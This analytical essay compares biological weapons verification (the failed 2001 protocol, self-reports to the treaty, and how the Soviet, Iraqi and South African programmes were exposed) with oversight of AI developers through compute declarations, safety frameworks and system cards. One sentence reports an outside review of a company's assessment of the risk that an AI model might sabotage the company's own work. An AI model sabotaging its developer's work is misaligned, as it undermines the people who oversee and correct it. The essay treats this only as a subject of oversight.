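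### The American case and the replies

On July 25, 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol even with changes (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Two weeks earlier, Edward Lacey, the State Department official who said that the treaty "hinges on intent", had made a similar case to Congress. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg wrote the fullest defence of the protocol that summer, after the American position had leaked but before Mahley spoke.

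Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the treaty, and that their number and locations kept changing. Lacey's examples included breweries and yogurt makers. Because a complete list was impossible, states would declare a somewhat arbitrary selection of sites, and visitors would see a random sample of that selection, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". He added that most visits would be in the countries with the largest biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

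Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 300 of them and receives 30 visits a year. A site picked at random has a 0.3% chance of a visit each year, but a weapons team doesn't choose its site at random. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought a government would ideally hide its programme in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If that plant is one of the 300, it has a 10% chance of a visit each year and about a 41% chance over five years. MacEachin expected a government to avoid the risk of a visit by moving the work to a secret site, where buying equipment is harder and any discovery looks worse.

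This reply depends on the declarations covering the plants most useful to a weapons programme, and Rosenberg herself notes that the draft exempted most pharmaceutical facilities. She blames the United States, which opposed declaring any production plants other than vaccine plants and then complained that the text left out relevant sites. Her charge of inconsistency seems fair, but a government could still have hidden a weapons programme in an undeclared drug factory.

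A useful chemical arsenal requires many tons of agent, whereas a comparable biological one, according to Lacey, requires only pounds. The equipment could fit in a small part of an ordinary building with no outward sign of it, so he argued that nobody could identify all the places that should be on the list.

The American programme is evidence against Lacey's premise. Meselson and colleagues describe X-201, one of several plants that the US Army built in Arkansas to produce bacterial weapons. X-201 and the plant that filled the munitions together needed two million gallons of water a day, 5 megawatts of electricity and an initial workforce of 858. Growing bacteria is only one step towards a reliable weapon, which also needs testing, devices to spread the agent and a means of delivery. But Meselson and colleagues concede that crude but very dangerous weapons take much less effort. Ward (2004),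 in *The BWC Protocol*, adds that better production technology had made stockpiles unnecessary, since a state could keep starter cultures and take over a legitimate factory when it wanted a weapon. Lacey's premise is therefore strong for a small or crude programme and weaker for a large military one.

Lacey thought that even if visitors came to the right building, its staff could hide or clean away the evidence. A challenge investigation would need approval before a team could travel, and the delay would probably give the violator enough time to do this. Anything suspicious that remained would have an innocent explanation, because the equipment is dual-use.

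The tanks remain after a site has been cleaned of bacteria, and Rosenberg says that visitors would have had to judge whether a site's capabilities made sense for its stated purpose. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, who had far greater powers than the protocol offered, became good at spotting such inconsistencies, though she admits that hard proof was more difficult to get. Meselson and colleagues suggest treating openness as evidence. Visitors could enter any room they chose and talk to any member of staff, and foreign scientists could work at a laboratory for long periods. Hiding a weapons team from a colleague who comes in every day is much harder than hiding it from a delegation that visits for a few days. But this works only where governments give up secret work at the declared sites, and it does nothing about undeclared ones.

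Mahley argued that visitors could learn trade secrets, such as a company's market size from its production capacity or an efficient process from the layout of its equipment. The protocol let companies conceal such details, but a company that did so often might look guilty. Rivals or hostile governments could then make accusations that the company could answer only by revealing more. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme, so it had the most to lose if visitors learned about gaps in its defences.

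Rosenberg replies that the protocol was less intrusive than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined and which covers many of the same facilities. Drug companies also routinely admit government inspectors. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations and concluded from all of them that visits would increase confidence and that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States submitted no official trials. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". Rosenberg has the better evidence on business secrets, but the trials are less informative about detection, because a site that volunteers for a trial has no weapons team to hide.

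Mahley's broader argument did not depend on the draft's weaknesses. He said American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information. If that is true, it hardly matters who weakened the text. But according to Rosenberg, the government had not published the details of its review, which made this conclusion hard for anyone else to check.

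The two sides also judged the protocol by different standards. American officials used "verifiable" to mean something close to Nitze's standard of timely detection. Rosenberg agrees that the protocol would have failed this test and says that nobody designed it to pass. Its purpose was transparency, which would make cheating riskier and more complicated. Mahley had described the goal in much the same way in 2000. Much of Lacey's testimony therefore refuted a claim that the protocol's supporters were not making.

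The real disagreement that remains is about deterrence. Mahley said the visits would provide nothing "remotely resembling a deterrent function", while Lacey accepted that challenge investigations could help deter cheating. MacEachin's argument gives some reason to think random visits would have helped too, by making the most convenient hiding places less attractive. We don't know how much they would have helped, because the protocol never took effect.

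### Who ended the talks

Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States, and the talks collapsed that August. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country not to support the protocol at the last session (*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thinks the negotiations would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to define more than a dozen of the treaty's terms. In response, a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed threshold quantities of each agent, below which a facility would count as compliant. Ward calls these "safe harbors" for weapons work. Russia wanted challenge investigations to be authorised only by the Security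 Council, where it has a veto, and to exclude evidence from defectors. Iran, China and others wanted to abolish the Australia Group, in which mostly Western states coordinate their controls on exports that could help weapons programmes. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on grounds of national security. On May 4, 2001, a group including China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to the old bracketed draft. Under the consensus rule, their request was enough to stall Tóth's compromise.

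Ward was defending his own government's record, but these demands appear in the negotiating documents he cites. Because of them, any agreement would probably have come late and been weaker still, but they don't show that failure was inevitable. By Ward's own account, China and several developing countries also attacked the final compromise texts of the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, then accepted them after winning concessions. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, said the administration would have embraced the protocol.

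Some of the same disputes continue today. A working group has spent four years preparing proposals for the treaty's next review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the group's seven areas: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for states under attack, and organisation and finance. At its August 2026 session, the group made progress on plans for a body to review new science, but with five negotiating days left, delegates still disagreed about controls on transfers of materials and technology, as they had in the 1990s.

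That final session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on their report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The proposals included a path towards stronger compliance and verification, so even if delegates agreed to all of them, the 2027 conference would receive only a plan for further work, and inspectors would still be some way off. Dando and Whitby think the ban is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, but that strengthening it when the chance comes will require declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

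In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he didn't explain how it would work. AI could plausibly help with Mahley's problem of too many sites by comparing declarations with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images across thousands of laboratories. It would help less with Lacey's problem, because it couldn't detect a weapons team that works in one room and leaves no trace in any of those records.

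### Whether AI is more like chemistry or biology

Mahley also explained why inspection suits chemical weapons better. Their immediate precursors, the ingredients from which a state makes the final agent, have legitimate uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants produce them. Those plants need recognisable equipment because the precursors are toxic and corrosive. States can therefore declare all the plants, inspectors can visit each one regularly, and any undeclared plant is suspicious in itself.

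A large AI training run resembles chemistry in this respect. Few places can house 30,000 advanced chips. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster needs some 42 megawatts, about eight times as much as the X-201 plant. If owners had to declare such clusters, an undeclared one would raise the same questions as an undeclared precursor plant.

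This advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. In two years, about 830 chips might be enough, and they would draw little more than one megawatt. Many ordinary data centres could supply that, so the list of relevant sites would start to look like Mahley's. Fine-tuning and distillation are already close to the biological case. A stored copy of a model is an even harder case, because a thief who has the weights has the finished model, while a weapons team with a starter culture still has to grow it.

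Finding a computing cluster of any size does not reveal what it is computing, just as finding a fermenter does not reveal what will grow in it. Removing the evidence may be even easier in AI than in biology, since an operator can delete files in seconds, although the chips, purchase records and electricity bills remain. But engineers may be able to make computers keep records of their own work that an outsider can trust, an option biology did not have in 2001.

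The concern about secrets applies to AI almost unchanged. An inspector could memorise a leading developer's training methods or copy its model weights, and much of the developer's advantage lies in these. A government that uses AI for defence would have reasons like Mahley's for keeping inspectors out.

Politics could prevent an agreement even where the technical case is good. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) doubts that an agreement is possible until the leaders of the major powers see the same threat, and thinks that China believes it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development. He argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder, as happened in the Ad Hoc Group. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Countries might well use the same tactic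 when negotiating a limit on training compute. A country whose best models need 5 × 10^25 operations could readily accept a ban on training above 10^26, since the ban would restrict only its rivals.

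## Voluntary reports: the biological weapons forms and AI companies' disclosures

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its parties rely mainly on reports that each state writes about itself, called confidence-building measures. AI companies publish similar reports about their own work. Governments and companies agree to such reports far more readily than to inspections, so it matters how much the reports can prove.

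### How the forms work

The parties agreed on the measures in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The convention's support unit, a UN office with a handful of staff, tells their story in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). At first states exchanged information on laboratories, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. They added questions about biodefence and past weapons programmes only in 1991, and dropped the form on scientific contacts in 2011. Six forms remain:

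- Form A covers high-containment laboratories and national biodefence programmes.
- Form B covers outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern.
- Form C covers what the state does to encourage scientists to publish relevant research.
- Form E covers laws and regulations.
- Form F covers past biological weapons and biodefence programmes.
- Form G covers plants that make human vaccines.

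A cover sheet lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The state's completed forms, known as a return, cover the previous calendar year and are due at the support unit by April 15. The unit posts the return on a website that every party can read. The public can read it only if the state agrees, and in August 2025 about 65% of that year's returns were restricted.

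The unit can count returns but has no mandate to analyse what they contain. Other governments could analyse them, but few seem to. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit asked the national officials who prepare returns whether they read those of other countries. Of the 60 or so who answered, 29% said they never did and only 7% said they did regularly, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of talks in Geneva. The unit's chief told delegates at those talks that the measures were not designed to assess compliance.

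### Who files

States filed 17 returns in 1987, 43 in 1991 and 41 in 2001. In 2021 they filed 92, and half of the parties took part for the first time. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. The support unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025) reports another 108 by September 12, 2025, when the treaty had 189 parties. About four in ten parties therefore still file nothing in a given year, although the number that have never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

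A country's failure to submit its form is weak evidence of wrongdoing. CBW Events reported that Bhutan told the 2025 talks the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will. In many countries, the responsible official has no legal power to demand information from laboratories or other ministries. The parties also disagree about whether they have to file, because they originally called the measures "politically binding", which some read as an obligation and others as encouragement.

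Regular filing is also weak evidence of innocence. The UN's table lists reports from the United States, Britain and Russia for every year from 1987 to 2021, and from China for every year from 1989. The states with the most to report generally do file, so higher participation would mostly add countries with small biological sectors.

### What the Soviet Union and Russia reported

The first five returns in Russia's row must be Soviet, because the Soviet Union existed until December 1991. It evidently filed every year while breaking the treaty on a huge scale. Its secret weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in those years, according to Milton Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

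The early forms also made evasion easy. They had no questions about military biodefence or past weapons work, so an official could list an institute, describe its vaccine research and leave out everything else. Even complete answers to the 1987 questions might not have exposed the programme.

In its 1992 return, however, Russia used the new Form F to acknowledge that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. By then defectors had described the programme to Western governments and the state that had hidden it no longer existed, so pressures other than the form had produced the admission. In a joint statement with the United States and Britain that September, published by FAS, Russia listed the return among the steps it had taken to resolve their concerns and agreed to provide "further clarification" of what it had written in Form F. The two Western governments evidently thought the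 account incomplete, but they now had a signed document to question, which they had lacked in the 1980s.

No one could insist that South Africa correct its declaration of the apartheid government's chemical and biological warfare programme. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard public testimony about the programme in 1998. Rappert and Gould's *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014) examines why South Africa had still not revised the declaration sixteen years later, although it had filed a return every year since 1995.

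### What users of the forms think of them

For *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 53 people who work with these forms how useful the forms are. The interviewees came from 24 countries and included 38 members of national delegations and 15 independent experts. The researchers had invited more than 160 people and offices, so the sample probably leans towards people who care about the forms. They collected opinions and did not test whether any submitted form was accurate.

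Many interviewees valued the forms because governments learned about themselves by filling them in. An official has to find out which ministries and laboratories do relevant work and whom to call there, and may discover that a law is missing. Poorer countries also used completed forms to find partners for joint research. But a state would get most of these benefits even if no other country read its form.

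Interviewees trusted the returns much less as evidence about other countries. They suspected some states of deliberately leaving out forbidden work, and thought states unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. They also saw many innocent errors, because countries interpret "biodefence" differently and officials lack time to check their facts. The forms concentrate on laboratories with the highest level of containment, but scientists can do much dangerous work at lower levels. Laboratory space and staff numbers once gave some idea of a programme's size, but they indicate less now that small teams can do what used to require large plants.

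Even a reader who notices something odd has no set procedure for asking about it. A few delegations had raised questions privately with another government. Others liked the idea of routine follow-up but worried that it would seem confrontational and discourage states from filing. Language is another barrier because states may file in any of six official languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating everything by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. Machine translation has probably made this the easiest of the problems to fix.

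### How an unchecked report becomes evidence

An honest state can use a report to allay suspicion early. Suppose satellite photographs show a new secure laboratory beside an army base. If last year's Form A listed the building and described the vaccine research inside, neighbouring states can compare that explanation with the scientists' publications instead of guessing what the laboratory is for.

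A state that is cheating can submit the same reassuring description as an honest one, so the form alone barely helps to tell them apart. But it does put the state's claims on record. Analysts who later learn of an unlisted laboratory from a scientific paper, a customs record or a defector can compare it with what the state reported. Without the form, they would know that the laboratory exists but have no report for it to contradict.

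How much such a gap proves depends on how careful the honest states are. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a covert programme, then finds a laboratory missing from its Form A. Suppose also that analysts would find such a gap for 60% of cheats and, because of carelessness, for 10% of honest states. The chance that this country is cheating rises to

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 24%

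If only 2% of honest states had such gaps, the same discovery would raise it to about 61%. The figures are invented, but they show how sloppy reporting by honest states makes dishonest ones harder to detect.

This conflicts with the campaign for more returns. The parties have encouraged newcomers to start with one or two forms and add the rest later, and agreed that a "less than perfect" return would have no negative consequences. That is reasonable for a small health ministry, but it also gives a state that is cheating a respectable excuse for leaving something out. States could reduce the problem by marking each form complete or incomplete, so that they would still have to explain a gap in a form marked complete.

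Fixed categories help for a similar reason. A state that can choose what to write about can leave out a weapons laboratory without lying. But Form F covers past weapons programmes, so a state that had one must admit it, falsely tick "nothing to declare", or leave a conspicuous blank. Asking every state the same questions each year also lets readers notice if a country's secure laboratory space doubles while its stated research stays the same.

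But the forms' questions have changed little since 1991, and questions that never change go out of date. CBW Events points out that shorter forms may yield less useful information, while longer ones may bring in fewer returns. Politics also makes the forms harder to change. Russia has proposed a new form on military biological work that states carry out abroad, and was still pressing for it in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Several of the Johns Hopkins interviewees considered the proposal politically motivated. One would have liked the information in principle but feared that it would feed disinformation.

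### What AI companies report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. Each framework describes the limits a company sets for its own models, how it plans to test them, and what it plans to do if safeguards fall short. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. California has since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, but elsewhere they are mostly voluntary.

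A framework describes what a company plans to do. When they release a model, many developers also publish a system card that describes the tests they ran, how the model scored and which safeguards they added. Some cards run to hundreds of pages and contain far more technical detail than a biological weapons form.

The weakness of the AI companies' disclosures is that each company designs its own form. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, and the 2025 revision dropped it. There may have been good reasons for the change, but it ended a series of results that outsiders could have followed from model to model. Companies also decide when a report is due, whereas a state that files no biological weapons form is visibly missing from a list of 189 states. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card on the grounds that it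 was not a frontier model.

The G7 group of wealthy democracies has tried to supply a common form. Through what it calls the Hiroshima process, it wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, opened a questionnaire based on the code. Its seven sections cover:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
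- public reporting on AI systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- labelling of AI-generated content
- research on safety
- benefits to society

By September 2025, twenty organisations had answered, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

Because the companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than system cards. But most answers describe policy, and a sentence such as "we restrict access to model weights" could be true of an excellent security system or a poor one, so later evidence could hardly contradict it. It would be much riskier to falsely state that 40 named employees can copy the weights, because a single leaked access log could disprove the statement.

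Some companies invite outsiders to check part of their work. In 2025, Anthropic let METR read an unredacted version of its report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, and METR published its own review. Such a review gives readers a second source, but the company chooses the reviewer and the subject, and a company with something to hide doesn't have to invite anyone.

AI reports have one advantage over the biological forms, but only after deployment. Once a company releases a model, thousands of people can test the claims in its system card, while no outsider can test the claims about a laboratory listed on Form A. Before release, a claim about a model's abilities is about as hard to check as a claim about a closed laboratory. A claim about who holds the weights is still that hard to check after release.

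A form covering the development and holding of AI models would therefore need to ask for facts that can be checked against other records. A company could report how many advanced chips it uses and where they are, the date and training compute of every run above a set size, when it began using each model internally, and which organisations hold a copy of the weights. Outsiders misjudged the compute used to train Anthropic's models by a factor of three or more, so even one accurate compute figure per model would have improved their estimates. Companies would regard some of this information as secret, but they could share it only with governments, much as most states restrict access to their biological weapons forms.

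A company determined to cheat would leave its secret cluster off the form. But if someone else found the cluster, the company could no longer claim that it had never been asked to disclose it.

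## How secret biological weapons programmes were hidden and found

To catch a false declaration, governments need evidence that the cheating state did not supply. It took them years to get such evidence about each of the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, and they then found it hard to act on what they had learned.

### The Soviet programme and its cover

Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, about four months before they signed the treaty banning such weapons. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Milton Leitenberg divided the expanded programme into four main parts. Three belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and the fourth was Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation.

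Biopreparat was good cover because a modern economy needs biotechnology institutes anyway. In 1974 a Soviet decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so a new institute with expensive equipment would not have looked odd. The programme also included at least seven or eight plants held in reserve to start production if a major war approached, and a reserve plant leaves much less evidence than one in full operation.

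Very few people knew about the whole Soviet programme. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the authorities classified it more highly than nuclear weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, it broke international law. He notes that a two-volume study based on interviews with senior Soviet military planners in the early 1990s never uses the words "biology" or "biological". The ministries that ran the arms industry had no part in modern biotechnology, so a foreign analyst who watched them closely would have learned nothing about the new programme.

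This secrecy is one reason estimates of the programme's staff differ so widely. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put the total at about 60,000. Estimates for Biopreparat alone tend to be nearer 30,000. The total depends on whether one includes the other ministries, the reserve plants, and people who did ordinary medical work in the same buildings. Even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions, and Russia still keeps the official documents secret, so outsiders can't determine the number.

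Western intelligence agencies had little evidence about the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote its fullest history, call American intelligence on it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). They thought it only a little better in the 1980s. They learned far more from interviews, some of them with about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, than from declassified records. They may be underrating the agencies, since an unknown number of American reports remain secret.

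### The accident at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, while the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city.

Both explanations fitted the little that outsiders knew. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and Soviet officials controlled the hospital records, the laboratory and the witnesses. Some respected Western scientists found the official account plausible, including Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later co-wrote the 1991 study of inspections. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to defend the official account.

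The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military compound, and farm animals had died along the same line further out. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the authorities showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Most of this evidence had existed since the spring of 1979, but it took outsiders more than 13 years to reach it.

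Even a quicker answer would have proved less than the accusers wanted, because a leak shows only that a laboratory held anthrax, which the treaty allows for work on vaccines. The military setting and the official lies made a weapons programme more likely, but the accident exposed only one of the 40 to 50 sites and gave no hint of Biopreparat's purpose.

### A defector and the denials

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He was the first insider to do so, nearly 18 years after the expansion began. British and American officials questioned him at length, and in March 1990 their governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme.

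It took Britain and the United States two more years to get an admission. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher or their officials pressed Soviet leaders about the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents that researchers later obtained prove he knew about it. The same documents show that from 1986 the leadership discussed destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the programme, which would have removed the most incriminating evidence while preserving the ability to make more weapons. A British and American team toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that seemed out of place in civilian research, but their hosts had an innocent explanation for everything.

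Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. By September, further defectors had convinced Britain and the United States that it was continuing, and the two governments pressed Russia into an agreement. In the joint statement by the US, UK and Russian governments, Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its test site, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. The other two governments could learn little from the percentages because they didn't know the starting figures. According to Leitenberg, Russia also promised access to the military's own biological sites.

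British and American officials visited four Russian sites in two trips, from October 5 to 16, 1993, and from January 10 to 21, 1994. Russian officials then visited three American sites and one British site in February and March. The British minister who gave these dates, in a written answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard, refused to name the sites, partly on grounds of commercial confidentiality. A joint working group met in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that September, where its topics included rules for visiting military laboratories. Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

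Western governments got further by paying for access. American and European programmes helped Biopreparat and agricultural sites convert to civilian work, and foreigners who worked with them could see that the conversion was real. This approach depended on the institutes needing foreign money, and it gave Western governments no access to the defence ministry's laboratories.

### Iraq's missing growth media

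Iraq is a better test of what inspectors can do, because they had powers there that no state has accepted voluntarily. Iraq signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the war over Kuwait. The UN Security Council then required it to disclose all its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes and to destroy the weapons under supervision. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), could inspect sites, interview staff and demand documents. Iraq still hid its biological programme from UNSCOM for about four years.

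Iraq's main production site for biological weapons was Al Hakam, which it described as an animal feed plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, the plant also made a bacterial pesticide. Several sources later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that this work was a cover for keeping the equipment.

In April 1994 a team of 21 UNSCOM inspectors visited 30 Iraqi sites in 19 days and cleared two plants that had made biological weapons agents, Al Hakam and a vaccine plant at Daura. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007) summarises the episode from a book by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official. The team concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, the barriers that keep dangerous microbes away from workers and neighbours. It also reported that UNSCOM now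 knew essentially everything about Iraq's biological work. Some members of the team were furious about these conclusions.

The team wrongly assumed that a secret weapons plant would follow ordinary safety standards. Some inspectors evidently believed the story about animal feed, although the former head of Iraq's programme told CNN in 2003 that "the inspectors were not fooled" by it. But the team did recommend further monitoring. A second team returned in May and June and tagged and photographed 330 pieces of equipment at 31 sites, which gave later inspectors a record to compare with Iraq's claims.

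UNSCOM exposed the programme mainly through a material balance, which compares what a party acquired with what it can account for. The material was growth media, the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* sets out the figures from an account by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who led the biological monitoring. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth media before 1991. Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, which left

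42 − 22 = 20 tonnes

that Iraq had to explain. It said that hospitals had used the missing 20 tonnes to diagnose patients. Inspectors rejected this because neither the types nor the amounts suited Iraqi hospitals. They also noticed that some equipment at Al Hakam had design features that made no sense for producing animal feed. UNSCOM confronted Iraq with the evidence in early 1995, and in July Iraq admitted that it had built Al Hakam to make biological weapons.

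The method worked because Iraq had bought the growth media abroad and could not alter the sellers' records. Inspectors could enter the sites to count what was left, but they needed those records to know that any was missing. They also knew enough about hospitals to test Iraq's explanation, which they might otherwise have accepted.

A month after the admission, Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM then obtained a large cache of documents. UNSCOM's inspectors wrote in a report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" them for four years and that they had to revise their earlier favourable conclusions. They had reached most of those conclusions by taking Iraq's own declarations at face value.

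UNSCOM had forced Iraq to admit to its biological weapons programme in July, before Kamel left, so inspectors with trade records and wide powers could expose a major programme without a defector's help. But they did not know how much else Iraq was hiding until the documents arrived.

Kraatz-Wadsack believes that the monitoring from 1995 to 1998 deterred Iraq from restarting its biological weapons programme. She gives most of the credit to unannounced inspections, backed by teams who lived in the country. She is judging her own work, but the later searches broadly support her. The Iraq Survey Group heard reports that Iraq's intelligence service did small-scale work in the 1990s, but could not confirm most of them.

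### The false alarm of 2003

When UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, it could not draw up a material balance for the biological programme as a whole because it lacked reliable figures for what Iraq had made, used or destroyed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present. It often claimed that the records no longer existed, but UNSCOM had caught it lying about such records before.

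An incident involving chemical weapons shows how such a balance can go wrong. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so up to that many more might have been left over. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and kept it. The following month Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the information and the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure.

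UNSCOM was right that Iraq had to account for its weapons, but a failure to account for a weapon doesn't show that it still exists. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, while UNSCOM had estimated that it could have made 25,000. He presented the difference as evidence that Iraq was still armed. Hans Blix, who led the UN's new inspection team, warned the Council that month against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed. Powell also described mobile biological laboratories, relying largely on an Iraqi informant in Germany who later admitted that he had made them up.

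After the invasion that March, the Iraq Survey Group found no indication that Iraq had researched biological agents for weapons after 1991. It did find grounds for suspicion, including up to five laboratories that Iraq's intelligence service ran around Baghdad until the war. An employee of the city's central public health laboratory said the service had one there. Before a UN inspection in 1998, people moved secret documents from it to the director's house, and in December 2002, weeks after UN inspectors returned, they emptied it. The group judged that Iraq hoped to resume its weapons programme one day, but found no such programme under way.

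As with the yearly biological weapons forms, a gap in Iraq's records proved little if an innocent state could easily have had one too. Suppose that in early 2003 an official thought it equally likely that Iraq had hidden its old weapons or had destroyed them. Suppose also that 90% of states that hid their weapons would be unable to account for them, and so would 80% of states that had destroyed them secretly and kept poor records. The chance that Iraq was hiding weapons then rises from 50% to only

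(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

These figures are invented, but they show why the same method was much more informative in 1995. Inspectors could check Iraq's explanation for the growth media, and it failed the check. By 2003 the innocent explanation was secret destruction, which was mostly true but very hard for Iraq to prove.

The Soviet Union had made a similar error about the United States. President Nixon had ended the American programme, but when the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had also encouraged Soviet suspicion by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, for over a year after Nixon's announcement, that a secret American programme was continuing. Other American officials stopped this in 1971. Leitenberg doubts that the deception affected the Soviet decision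 to violate the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found such a programme, but the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that it existed.

### South Africa's front companies

South Africa joined the treaty in 1975 and began a chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981. The military ran it through front companies that looked like private research firms. Britain and the United States raised concerns with the government in 1994, around the time of the country's first democratic election. The public learned little until 1997, when police arrested the project's former head, Wouter Basson, on drug charges and found trunks of project documents. Public hearings followed in 1998, 17 years after the project began. The new government worried that publishing details could help other weapon-makers, but it had much less reason than its predecessor to deny the programme's existence.

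### What each source of evidence could show

Satellite photographs played a smaller part in these cases than one might expect. They could show test ranges, guarded compounds and new buildings, but a weapons plant and a vaccine plant can look the same from above. Coalition planners did not know what Al Hakam was, so their aircraft did not bomb it in 1991. Before the 2003 war, American analysts took tanker trucks at Iraqi depots as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.

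| Source of evidence | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Pasechnik revealed the scale of Biopreparat in 1989; Kamel's flight led to the Iraqi documents of 1995 | No Soviet insider defected for nearly 18 years; an Iraqi informant invented mobile laboratories |
| Accidents | The Sverdlovsk outbreak drew attention to a military laboratory | The cause stayed in dispute until 1992, and the outbreak revealed nothing about the other sites |
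| Procurement records | Twenty tonnes of missing growth media led to Iraq's admission of July 1995 | They reveal less about a state that makes its own supplies; gaps in Iraq's old accounts misled governments in 2003 |
| Visits | Inspectors noticed equipment at Al Hakam that did not fit its stated purpose | An earlier team cleared Al Hakam; the three-country visits never reached Russia's military laboratories |
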